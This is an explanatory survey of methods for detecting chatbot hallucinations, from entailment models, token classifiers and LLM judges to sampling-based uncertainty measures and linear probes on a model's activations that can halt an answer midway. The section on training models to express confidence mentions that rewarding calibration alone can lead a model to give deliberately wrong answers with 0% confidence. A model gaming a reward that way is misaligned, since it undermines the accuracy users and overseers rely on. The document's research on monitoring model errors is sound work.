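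An entailment model is a fairly small model that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. These outputs match the labels in the refund table. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested an entailment model called MiniCheck on RAGTruth and found that it ranked answers only moderately well. Within single tasks, such as summarizing, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.61, which is close to guessing. MiniCheck gave one verdict per answer in this test, so it might do better if it checked each claim separately.

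Token classifiers directly identify which tokens (words or parts of words) are unsupported. Kovács and Recski's LettuceDetect reads the source, question and answer together and estimates whether the source supports each token of the answer. It did much better than MiniCheck on RAGTruth, but it had been trained on other RAGTruth answers. It can fail badly on unfamiliar material. When *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested the large version on coding agents' answers, only 11% of the text it flagged was hallucinated, and it found only 37% of the hallucinated text. A newer version trained on a wider range of sources, including code, raised these figures to 60% and 61%.

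HaluGate combines a token classifier with an entailment model. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, from an open-source project that makes software for running language models, describes how it works:

1. A small classifier decides whether the user's question calls for a factual answer. A request for a poem skips the remaining steps.
2. HaluGate collects the results of any tools the chatbot used, such as a database lookup, to serve as the source.
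3. A token classifier marks unsupported words in the answer and joins neighbouring ones into phrases.
4. An entailment model compares each phrase with the source. HaluGate drops the flag if the source implies the phrase, and otherwise labels the phrase as contradicted or unverifiable.

In vLLM's example, a database lists the Eiffel Tower as built in 1887–1889 and 330 metres tall, but the chatbot gives 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate flags both errors. The operator can then block the answer, add a warning or only log the problem. If the chatbot used no tools, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and marks it as unverified.

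The first classifier's 96.4% accuracy applies only to recognising factual questions. On its own, the token classifier misses nearly half the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The entailment model can remove some of those false alarms, but it checks only flagged phrases, so it can't catch hallucinations that the token classifier missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the complete system. Longer sources also slow it down, from about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens to about 365 for 16,000.

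Microsoft researchers combined more kinds of evidence in a service that they presented in the industry track of NAACL 2025, a conference on language technology. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, first examined 500 outputs, mostly summaries, and found hallucinations in 34. New names accounted for only 5% of the errors that they could check against the source, so a search for unfamiliar names would have missed most of them. The service therefore uses three detectors:

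- an entity recogniser, which looks for names, dates and similar items that don't appear in the source
- an entailment model, which judges whether the source implies the text
- a span detector, which marks unsupported words

A set of decision trees combines the results into one score. On Microsoft's own test of 1,400 summaries, the span detector was the best of the three, with 61% precision and 67% recall. GPT-4 did about equally well but took 7.9 seconds per request, compared with 1.3 for the span detector.

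In a test on material like that in Microsoft's products, the combined service flagged 25 of 630 summary points, and a person confirmed 15 of these as hallucinations, a precision of 60%. On live traffic, GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of the flags. The human-checked figure is more reliable because the decision trees were trained on GPT-4's labels and would tend to share its errors. Neither figure measures how many hallucinations the service missed, and summaries may contain different errors from chatbot turns.

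An LLM judge can handle longer chains of reasoning than these small models, but it costs more to run. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes one that their employer, Datadog, sells in its software for monitoring AI applications. The judge lists every point on which the answer and the source seem to disagree, quotes both texts, and labels each point as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can withdraw an objection if the quotations agree. A second, smaller language model then puts the list into a fixed format, and ordinary code turns it into a verdict.

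In the vendor's own tests on RAGTruth, Datadog's judge had a precision of 79% and a recall of 83% using GPT-4o. A competitor's prompt, run on the same model, had a precision of 91% but a recall of only 68%. Datadog's judge had the better F1 score on RAGTruth, but the competitor's prompt did slightly better on the other benchmark Datadog tried.

Judges can also flag far too many answers. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge RAGTruth answers directly. It caught 95% of the hallucinated answers, averaged over three tasks, but its precision was only 48%. Splitting the answers into claims raised precision to 53%. Having the model turn the source into a database and look up the evidence there raised precision to 62% but lowered recall from 95% to 89%. A current judge would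 probably do better than either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the wide range of results suggests that an operator should test both the model and the exact prompt.

The table summarizes the five detectors. The figures come from different hardware and tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Detector | What it returns | Delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | One score per answer | 131 ms on an old graphics card | AUC 0.66 on RAGTruth |
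| LettuceDetect, large version | A score for each token | 81 ms on a data-centre graphics card | AUC 0.86 on RAGTruth |
| HaluGate | Flagged phrases with labels | Typically 76 ms, and 162 ms in the slowest 1% of cases | F1 0.59 for the token classifier alone |
| Microsoft's service | One score from three detectors | Typically 1.2 s, and 2.4 s in the slowest 2% | 15 of 25 flags correct |
| Datadog's judge | A list of disagreements with quotations | Two language model calls | F1 0.81 on RAGTruth |

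vLLM estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge takes 2–5 seconds and costs 1–3 cents per request, while HaluGate runs on an ordinary processor. A smaller judge is faster but may be useless. Rathmayr and colleagues tried one with three billion parameters that took 41 milliseconds per answer, but it almost never reported a hallucination.

### A Dutch support chatbot

Benchmarks don't show how well such a check would agree with the people who answer customers. In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) studied this at AFAS, a Dutch business software company that receives about 112,000 support questions a year. Its chatbot drafts answers from the help documents, and support staff check the drafts before customers see them. AFAS wanted to know whether an automatic check could take over some of the staff's checking.

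Lassche spent a day watching an experienced employee judge answers. The team then drew up a decision tree of how staff recognised untrue ones and turned it into simple rules. They ruled out an LLM judge as too slow, expensive and inconsistent. The resulting check gives a score from 1 to 5:

- An answer scores 1 if it names a button, menu item or setting that isn't in the retrieved documents.
- It scores 5 if it contains instructions that closely match a guide in the documents.
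- Otherwise, its score depends on several weaker signs, such as whether words that occur together in the answer also occur together in the documents.

The check covers only yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions. The team developed it on 79 answers that staff had rated from one to five stars for truthfulness, then tested it on 154 later answers.

| Automatic score | Answers staff rated one star | Answers staff rated five stars |
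|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 55% | 12% |
| Below 3 | 64% | 21% |
| Exactly 5 | 18% | 26% |

Blocking every answer with a score of 1 would stop 55% of the worst answers and 12% of the best. Sending every answer with the top score of 5 straight to customers would be much riskier, because 18% of the worst answers also got a 5. The rank correlation between the automatic scores and the staff's ratings was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.37 when the researchers translated the text into English, probably because their language software works better in English.

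These figures are imprecise because the test set had only 32 one-star answers, and the check didn't score all of them. The published percentages fit a sample of either 11 or 22. Staff also chose which answers to rate, and their truthfulness ratings partly reflected whether an answer was complete and relevant. The study is good evidence that a rule tailored to a company's documents can catch some serious errors with little compute, but not that it can replace the staff.

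### When support is misleading

A claim can be true even if the source doesn't support it. In one AFAS example, a user asked what the salary button does, and the chatbot replied that it shows a salary overview. The documents didn't say so, but the chatbot had apparently guessed correctly from the button's name. Datadog lets customers report only contradictions, which avoids flagging such answers. With the bereavement page as the source, that setting would still catch the false claim that passengers can apply after travel. But if the search had returned only the baggage policy, the detector would miss the claim because nothing in the source would contradict it.

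A source can also support a false claim. Min and colleagues found a chatbot repeating Wikipedia's statement that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A table elsewhere on Wikipedia correctly showed only one award. A detector that compared the answer with the first passage alone would have judged the claim fully supported. Biswas and Vernier acknowledge that their judge treats the source as correct, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. Such errors need to be fixed in the documents. At AFAS, ratings of the chatbot's answers helped the company find help pages that needed correcting.

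True sentences can mislead when a chatbot puts them together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although each sentence is still true. The researchers made misleading versions of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes by changing the order of events. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The same language model reached only 0.64 when it judged the whole text at once. Zheng and colleagues improved on the claim-by-claim methods by also checking the order of events.

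Shared names cause a similar problem. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) shows that language models sometimes combine true facts about different people with the same name into one false biography. FActScore overrates these biographies because it can find support for each fact on a page about one of those people. When Chiang used a version that accounts for shared names, the scores of four open models fell by more than 10%. A support chatbot could make the same mistake with two products or two kinds of refund. For example, "You can request a refund within 90 days" might be true of cancelled flights but not of bereavement fares.

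Some claims can't be checked without an earlier turn. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". Before looking for evidence, a detector has to rewrite this reply as a claim that names Harrison and the album. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date then supports the claim. WikiChat includes such a rewriting step, which also replaces phrases like "last year" with actual dates.

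Test sets can also contain wrong labels. *VISTA* (2025) describes a chatbot turn that the original annotators labelled unverifiable, but new annotators judged it supported after taking the earlier conversation into account. A detector that used the whole conversation to reach this better answer would be marked wrong under the original label.

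## Using the model's uncertainty as a warning

When a detector has no documents that cover a turn, it can use the model's own uncertainty, on the assumption that a model is less certain when it makes something up than when it has the answer. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. Lionel Messi appears often in training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the model gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the one the model picks may well be wrong.

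### The probability of each word

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step, then picks one. Let p_j be the probability of the token it picked at position j, p_j(w) the probability of any token w at that position, and J the number of tokens in the text. The usual measures are

- average surprise = −(1/J) Σ log p_j
- perplexity = exp(average surprise)
- maximum surprise = the largest value of −log p_j
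- entropy at position j = −Σ p_j(w) log p_j(w), summed over all tokens w

Averages can hide a single doubtful word. Suppose a sentence has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one token, the number in "within 90 days", with a probability of 0.1. The doubtful token raises the sentence's perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.16, but it raises the maximum surprise from 0.11 to 2.30.

Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't pick. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If 50 other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 2.65.

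Manakul and colleagues tested these measures on 238 Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each measure by its average precision across all levels of recall, so guessing would score 73%. Average surprise scored 83% and maximum surprise 88%.

### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, the method that Manakul and colleagues propose, needs only text. It puts the same question to the model N more times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and checks whether the new answers support each sentence of the original. In the most accurate version, a language model makes this judgement. If x_n is 0 when sample n supports the sentence, 1 when it doesn't and 0.5 when the verdict is unclear, the sentence's score is

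S = (1/N) Σ x_n

If 15 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, the sentence scores 0.75. With 20 samples, the version that uses a language model to judge support had an average precision of 93%. Replacing the language model with a small entailment model gave 92.5% with much less computation.

The articles had about eight sentences each, so 20 samples required about 160 judgements per article. Using only four samples lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole articles only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, which suggests that a chatbot with the right document should check its answers against that first.

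Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, score the whole question rather than each sentence. They sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, scaled so that the groups add up to 1, then

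semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples as P(c). It needs no token probabilities and worked about as well.

Suppose someone asks an airline's chatbot ten times whether a passenger who has already travelled can still get the bereavement fare.

| Meaning of the answer | Samples | Share P | −P log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, within 90 days | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
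| No | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Yes, within 30 days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all of them are wrong.

A majority vote would pick the false answer here, but the entropy could still trigger a warning. The entropy wouldn't show which answer is wrong, because it would be the same if seven samples had been "no" and two had been "90 days".

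Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treats every wording as a different answer. Later retests were less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) often reported AUCs between 0.50 and 0.66, and *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that on small models the scores tended to be higher for correct answers.

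The original tests also left out the passages that came with some of the questions, because models given the passages made too few errors to study. The results therefore concern what a model retained from training, and are weaker evidence about a support chatbot with a help page in its input.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models judge their own answers. The model answers a question, then receives the question again with its proposed answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it assigns to "(A)", called P(True), estimates the chance that the answer is correct.

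Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and not very informative. It improved when the prompt included 20 examples. Including several of the model's own attempts also helped, especially for short answers. In one illustration, the model judges the answer "James Monroe" to a question about the third US president after being given five attempts, two of which say Thomas Jefferson. Models tended to judge their own answers plausible, and they could more easily sort a smaller model's answers into right and wrong.

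Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. This estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", could serve as a test for knowledge gaps, and it rose when the prompt included a relevant source. After training only on trivia, the largest model had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion task. Training on that task as well raised its AUC there to 0.85, so an operator would probably need to train on examples from the chatbot's own subject.

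The simplest approach is to ask for a confidence between 0 and 100 along with the answer. This works with any chatbot, but the number is useful only if it tracks accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure sorts n answers into groups B_m by confidence and computes

expected calibration error = Σ (|B_m|/n) × |accuracy of B_m − average confidence of B_m|

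Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets half of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful warnings. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so using it to detect wrong ones works no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5).

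### Uncertainty without an error

A model's answers can vary because there are many ways to be right. Grouping answers by meaning mostly handles the easiest case, different wordings, but the groups can be too fine. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

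Questions with several correct answers are harder. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests them with 539 sets of three related questions:

- one with a single correct answer
- one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"
- one too vague to answer without more information

If half the samples name the Royalists and half the Parliamentarians, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. That is close to the 0.80 in the refund example, even though every answer here is correct.

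The researchers tried 16 uncertainty measures on five models. They scored each measure by how much it helps to discard the most uncertain answers first, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. On the vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with vague questions |
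|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 measures did worse in both of the harder settings. The models looked too uncertain when a question had several correct answers and too certain when it was vague. For example, a user might ask "Can I still get my refund?" without naming the fare, and the chatbot might assume a cancelled flight in every sample. The samples would agree, but the chatbot should have asked which fare the user meant.

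A separate test for vague questions could help. Existing tests usually reword the question several times or query several models, which *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes as too slow for answering medical questions in real time.

### Errors made with high certainty

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change with the random choices made during writing. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

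A chatbot can also repeat a mistake for reasons outside the model. If the only help page is out of date, every sample will probably repeat the old rule. If an Air Canada employee typed the bereavement answer into a script, repeated questions would have produced identical replies and an entropy of 0.

Models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they can answer the question correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) collected such errors using the method from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, which changes the text around questions that a model has already answered correctly six times. The added text was either a child's polite request for help with a school project or a description of two students taking a test, with deliberate spelling mistakes. The paper measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer by the probability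 of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

Even with the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 10–40% of the wrong answers counted as "certain". These percentages cover only errors that a model made despite knowing the answer, so they don't show how many of a chatbot's hallucinations an uncertainty check would miss.

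For one Llama model, the lists of high-certainty errors from the two versions of the added text overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random samples of its errors, so the high-certainty errors were not just noise. A larger model was no less prone to them. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar range of 9–43% and finds that some methods of preventing hallucinations do well on average but fail disproportionately on these cases. Both studies again used fairly small models from 2024.

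Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. An operator who set a warning threshold on one version of a model would therefore have to reset it for the next.

Low certainty doesn't show why an answer is wrong. *HACK* sorts errors by both knowledge and certainty, and describes low-certainty errors both when the model has the necessary knowledge and when it doesn't. Uncertainty can therefore help flag hallucinations, but it is a poor basis for telling maintainers that a document is missing.

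### Long answers

A long answer needs an uncertainty score for each claim. Two sampled answers about the same person may cover different parts of their life, so the answers can differ without contradicting each other. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most existing uncertainty measures don't apply directly to single claims, and proposes ways to adapt them.

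Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions that the claim would answer. For example, a model could turn "The deadline is 90 days after the ticket's issue" into "When is the deadline for a bereavement refund?" They then sample three new answers to each question from the model and calculate the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true when tested on 150 claims from biographies of 21 people.

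*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares this approach with several others. The simplest takes m fresh answers to the original question and has an entailment model estimate the probability e_j that answer j implies the claim. The claim's confidence is the average:

confidence = (1/m) Σ e_j

This did as well as or better than the more complicated methods, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. It also takes less computation than writing new questions. For an answer with 35 claims, ten samples require ten extra answers and 350 quick entailment checks. Asking one question per claim and generating three answers to each would require 105 extra answers, though they would be shorter.

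In a support chatbot, the simple score is low for a true deadline in the original answer if the fresh answers describe the fare correctly but don't mention the deadline. A system can use claim scores to remove doubtful claims before delivering the answer, which made long answers considerably more accurate in the study. An operator would have to check that this doesn't also remove correct details that the model mentions only occasionally.

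### Models trained to reason

Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whether or not the model's stated confidence was justified. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that such training often makes calibration worse and leaves models overconfident.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 to rate their confidence in their answers to five sets of questions. The ratings were often above 85% even when the answer was wrong. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong.

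The researchers then gave the reasoning to a model a second time and told it to look for flaws and restate its confidence in the original answer. Calibration improved for OpenAI's o3-mini and for DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The operator would therefore have to test this step on each model, and the second round of reasoning adds to the delay.

Newer research trains models to express their confidence. Rewarding calibration alone can encourage wrong answers, because a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore rewards both correctness and calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the errors that remained after calibration training came with low confidence, and reasoning accuracy didn't suffer. With a model trained this way, an operator could flag low-confidence turns in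 real time without sampling more answers.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models that write their confidence as text tend to use only a handful of values. If a chatbot gives only 90, 95 or 100, the operator has little choice of threshold. The paper's method, CREDO, reads a continuous value from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens. It had the best accuracy and calibration in tests on mathematics and code, but it requires access to the model's training as well as its probabilities.

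### What a live system can afford

The measures differ in how much extra text they require and what the model's provider must expose.

| Measure | Extra text from the model | Token probabilities needed? | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and entropy of each token | None | Yes | As each token appears |
| Perplexity | None | Yes | When the answer is complete |
| Stated confidence | A number | No | With the answer |
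| P(True) | One short judgement, plus several answers in the stronger version | Yes | Shortly after the answer |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 answers in the original test | No | After the samples and comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers | Only in the standard version | After the samples and comparisons |

A system can write the samples in parallel with the main answer, so ten samples don't make the user wait ten times as long. The operator still pays for all of them, and the comparison can't finish until the slowest sample does. If all ten answers differ in meaning, grouping them takes 90 entailment checks, two for each of the 45 pairs. A chatbot that shows each word as it writes would probably have displayed the false claim before the checks finished.

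Sampling several answers takes more computation but doesn't always improve detection. On question answering, the perplexity of a single answer did at least as well as SelfCheckGPT with five samples for all four main models that Li and colleagues retested. An operator with access to token probabilities could start with perplexity and add sampling only if sampling catches more errors in the chatbot's own conversations.

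Many commercial interfaces don't provide some or all of a model's token probabilities. GPT-4's weren't available when Farquhar and colleagues began their work, but were by the time they published. Mei and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading closed reasoning models generally withheld them. GPT-3's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step, so Manakul and colleagues could only approximate the entropy.

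Another model's probabilities are a poor substitute for the chatbot's own. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA to score GPT-3's sentences, average surprise had an average precision of 75%, compared with 83% for GPT-3's own probabilities and 73% for guessing. Entropy did better, at 81%, but was still well below SelfCheckGPT. A second model may give a common word a low probability because it would have phrased the sentence differently.

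## Reading the model's internal activity while it writes

The intermediate results a model computes before its token probabilities also contain information about errors. A detector with access to them can score each word as the model writes it, without sampling more answers or searching for evidence.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the numbers in it are called activations. Meta's Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 activations per token. A single activation rarely means much, but the overall pattern may differ between tokens in true and false statements.

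A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a difference. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. To train the probe, researchers run the model on text with known labels, store the hidden states, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model doesn't change. It already computes the hidden states as it writes, so the probe adds almost no delay. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), probes took 1.3–6.7 milliseconds, while writing the answer took 4.3 seconds.

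In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. The 6,084 statements covered six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and the network was always tested on a topic left out of its training. Its average accuracy was 71% with one model and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would score 50%. It did worse on 245 sentences that the first model had written itself, with a best accuracy of 64%, or 71% after the researchers adjusted the classification threshold.

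Some probes predict uncertainty or missing knowledge instead of truth. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated their semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. This training required no labels marking answers as true or false. In use, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the hidden state at the end of the question. It worked better on new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but less well than sampling the answers. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) treats a question as unknown to a model if five sampled answers are all wrong. Its best probes recognised unknown questions with more than 85% accuracy in most set-ups, so a similar probe could help find gaps in what a model learned.

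### Labels for individual words

Most of these tests used single sentences or short answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted to find errors inside answers several paragraphs long while the model was still writing them. Training a probe to do this requires labels for individual tokens.

Claims are awkward to label this way because a claim is often complete only at the end of a sentence, and splitting text into claims usually rewords it, so the claims no longer match particular tokens. Obeso and colleagues therefore labelled entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end, and a false claim usually contains one that the model has invented or misused.

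They collected about 25,000 prompts on specialised topics, notable people, research literature and landmark court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, so that the answers would contain many entities to check. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence, and labelled them as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify. The instructions were to treat a real name as wrong if it didn't fit the sentence. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations.

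The annotating model sometimes hallucinated too. In one case, it marked a $5 million investment in Facebook as wrong although the answer never mentioned the investor. A program therefore discarded any label whose words didn't appear in the answer.

To check the labels, the researchers had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The annotation process found 80.6% of the inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Separately, a person who searched the web independently agreed with 84% of 50 labels. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

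The annotating model correctly labelled every phrase it selected that contained a planted error, so the errors it missed were all in text it hadn't selected for checking. This affects the test results as well as the training, because the researchers scored the probe only on selected entities, which left out any error the annotating model had overlooked.

### Training on the most suspicious token

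Obeso and colleagues apply the formula above to every token, using the hidden state from a layer 95% of the way through the model. This gives each token i a probability p_i of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest p_i among its tokens.

Training on every token separately would cause a problem, because a labelled phrase is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The researchers therefore minimise a loss with two parts:

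L = (1 − ω) Σ a_i × BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ BCE(y_s, max p_i)

The first sum covers all tokens and the second covers all labelled entities. The label y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight a_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for tokens outside, which are far more numerous.

Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the date is a hallucination. Before weighting, the first part adds 6.32 to the loss, mostly because "born" and "in" score low. The second part adds only 0.11, because it needs only one token to score high. If the date is correct, the second part adds 2.30, because every token should score low and one scores 0.9. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and then focuses on the most informative one in each entity.

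### An adapter that changes the model

The researchers also tried adding a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra trainable weights in the layers below the probe. The adapter can make hallucinations easier to detect, but it also changes what the model writes. To measure both effects on Llama-3.1-8B, they tracked how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, accuracy on MMLU (a general knowledge test), and the probe's AUC on long answers.

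| Set-up | Preferred to the original | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 50% (the same model) | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapter, no restriction | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, default training | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, strong penalty for changing the output | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The penalty in the last row is based on KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's token probabilities move from the original's. It prevented the damage with almost no loss in detection. But most of the paper's main results for the adapter come from the default training, so an operator using an adapter should expect either slightly lower detection scores than those reported or worse answers.

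Some adapted models became more cautious even though their training rewarded only detection and ordinary text prediction. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match. With an adapter, it still gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm the answer. The researchers describe such cases as anecdotal.

### Results on long and short answers

The table gives each method's AUC for Llama-3.3-70B, followed by its recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

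| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 30% | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.64, 24% | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81, 50% | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.78, 43% | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

On long answers, even the plain linear probe did far better than the uncertainty measures. Semantic entropy may be at a disadvantage there. To score an entity, the researchers cut the answer off just before it and sampled ten continuations. If the text so far is "Her other books include", the continuations can differ widely and all be true.

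Asking the models directly did no better. Obeso and colleagues showed the models sentences from their own long answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models for this task barely helped.

The trivia scores probably overstate performance, because that test excluded borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly five times out of five or wrongly five times out of five. The long-answer results are more relevant to a chatbot. In those, even the best probe missed almost three in ten hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate. The false positive rate applies to each entity, so a turn with many entities has many chances of a false alarm.

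### Using a probe on other text and other models

A probe trained on long answers worked well on short ones, with an AUC less than 0.05 below that of a probe trained on short answers. Probes trained on short trivia answers did worse on long answers, where their AUC stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but they aren't an adequate substitute for long ones as training data.

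Probes also worked on text written by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with an adapter on each of five models, then tested it on text from the other four. The AUC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. An operator whose chatbot runs on a closed model could therefore pass its answers through an open model and probe that model's activations. The open model would have to process everything the chatbot writes.

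Larger models made better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to check. The researchers suggest that a small model may treat a true statement as false because it never learned the fact. For this reason, an open model checking a much stronger closed one could raise many false alarms.

Rathmayr and colleagues use a separate model in a similar way to compare answers with retrieved passages. On RAGTruth, their probe had an F1 score of 0.76, slightly below the 0.79 of a dedicated detector. The score fell to about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers. An operator who changes the separate model also has to train a new probe, because each probe fits only one model's hidden states.

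### Halting an answer midway

Scoring every token lets a system stop an answer before it is finished. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA's short factual questions. When any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the model and replaced its answer with "I don't know". The adapter in this test had the strong KL penalty, so it should have had little effect on the model's answers.

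For Llama-3.3-70B with a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and accuracy on those answers rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Those figures imply the following results per 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halting | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| Halting at 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 81 |

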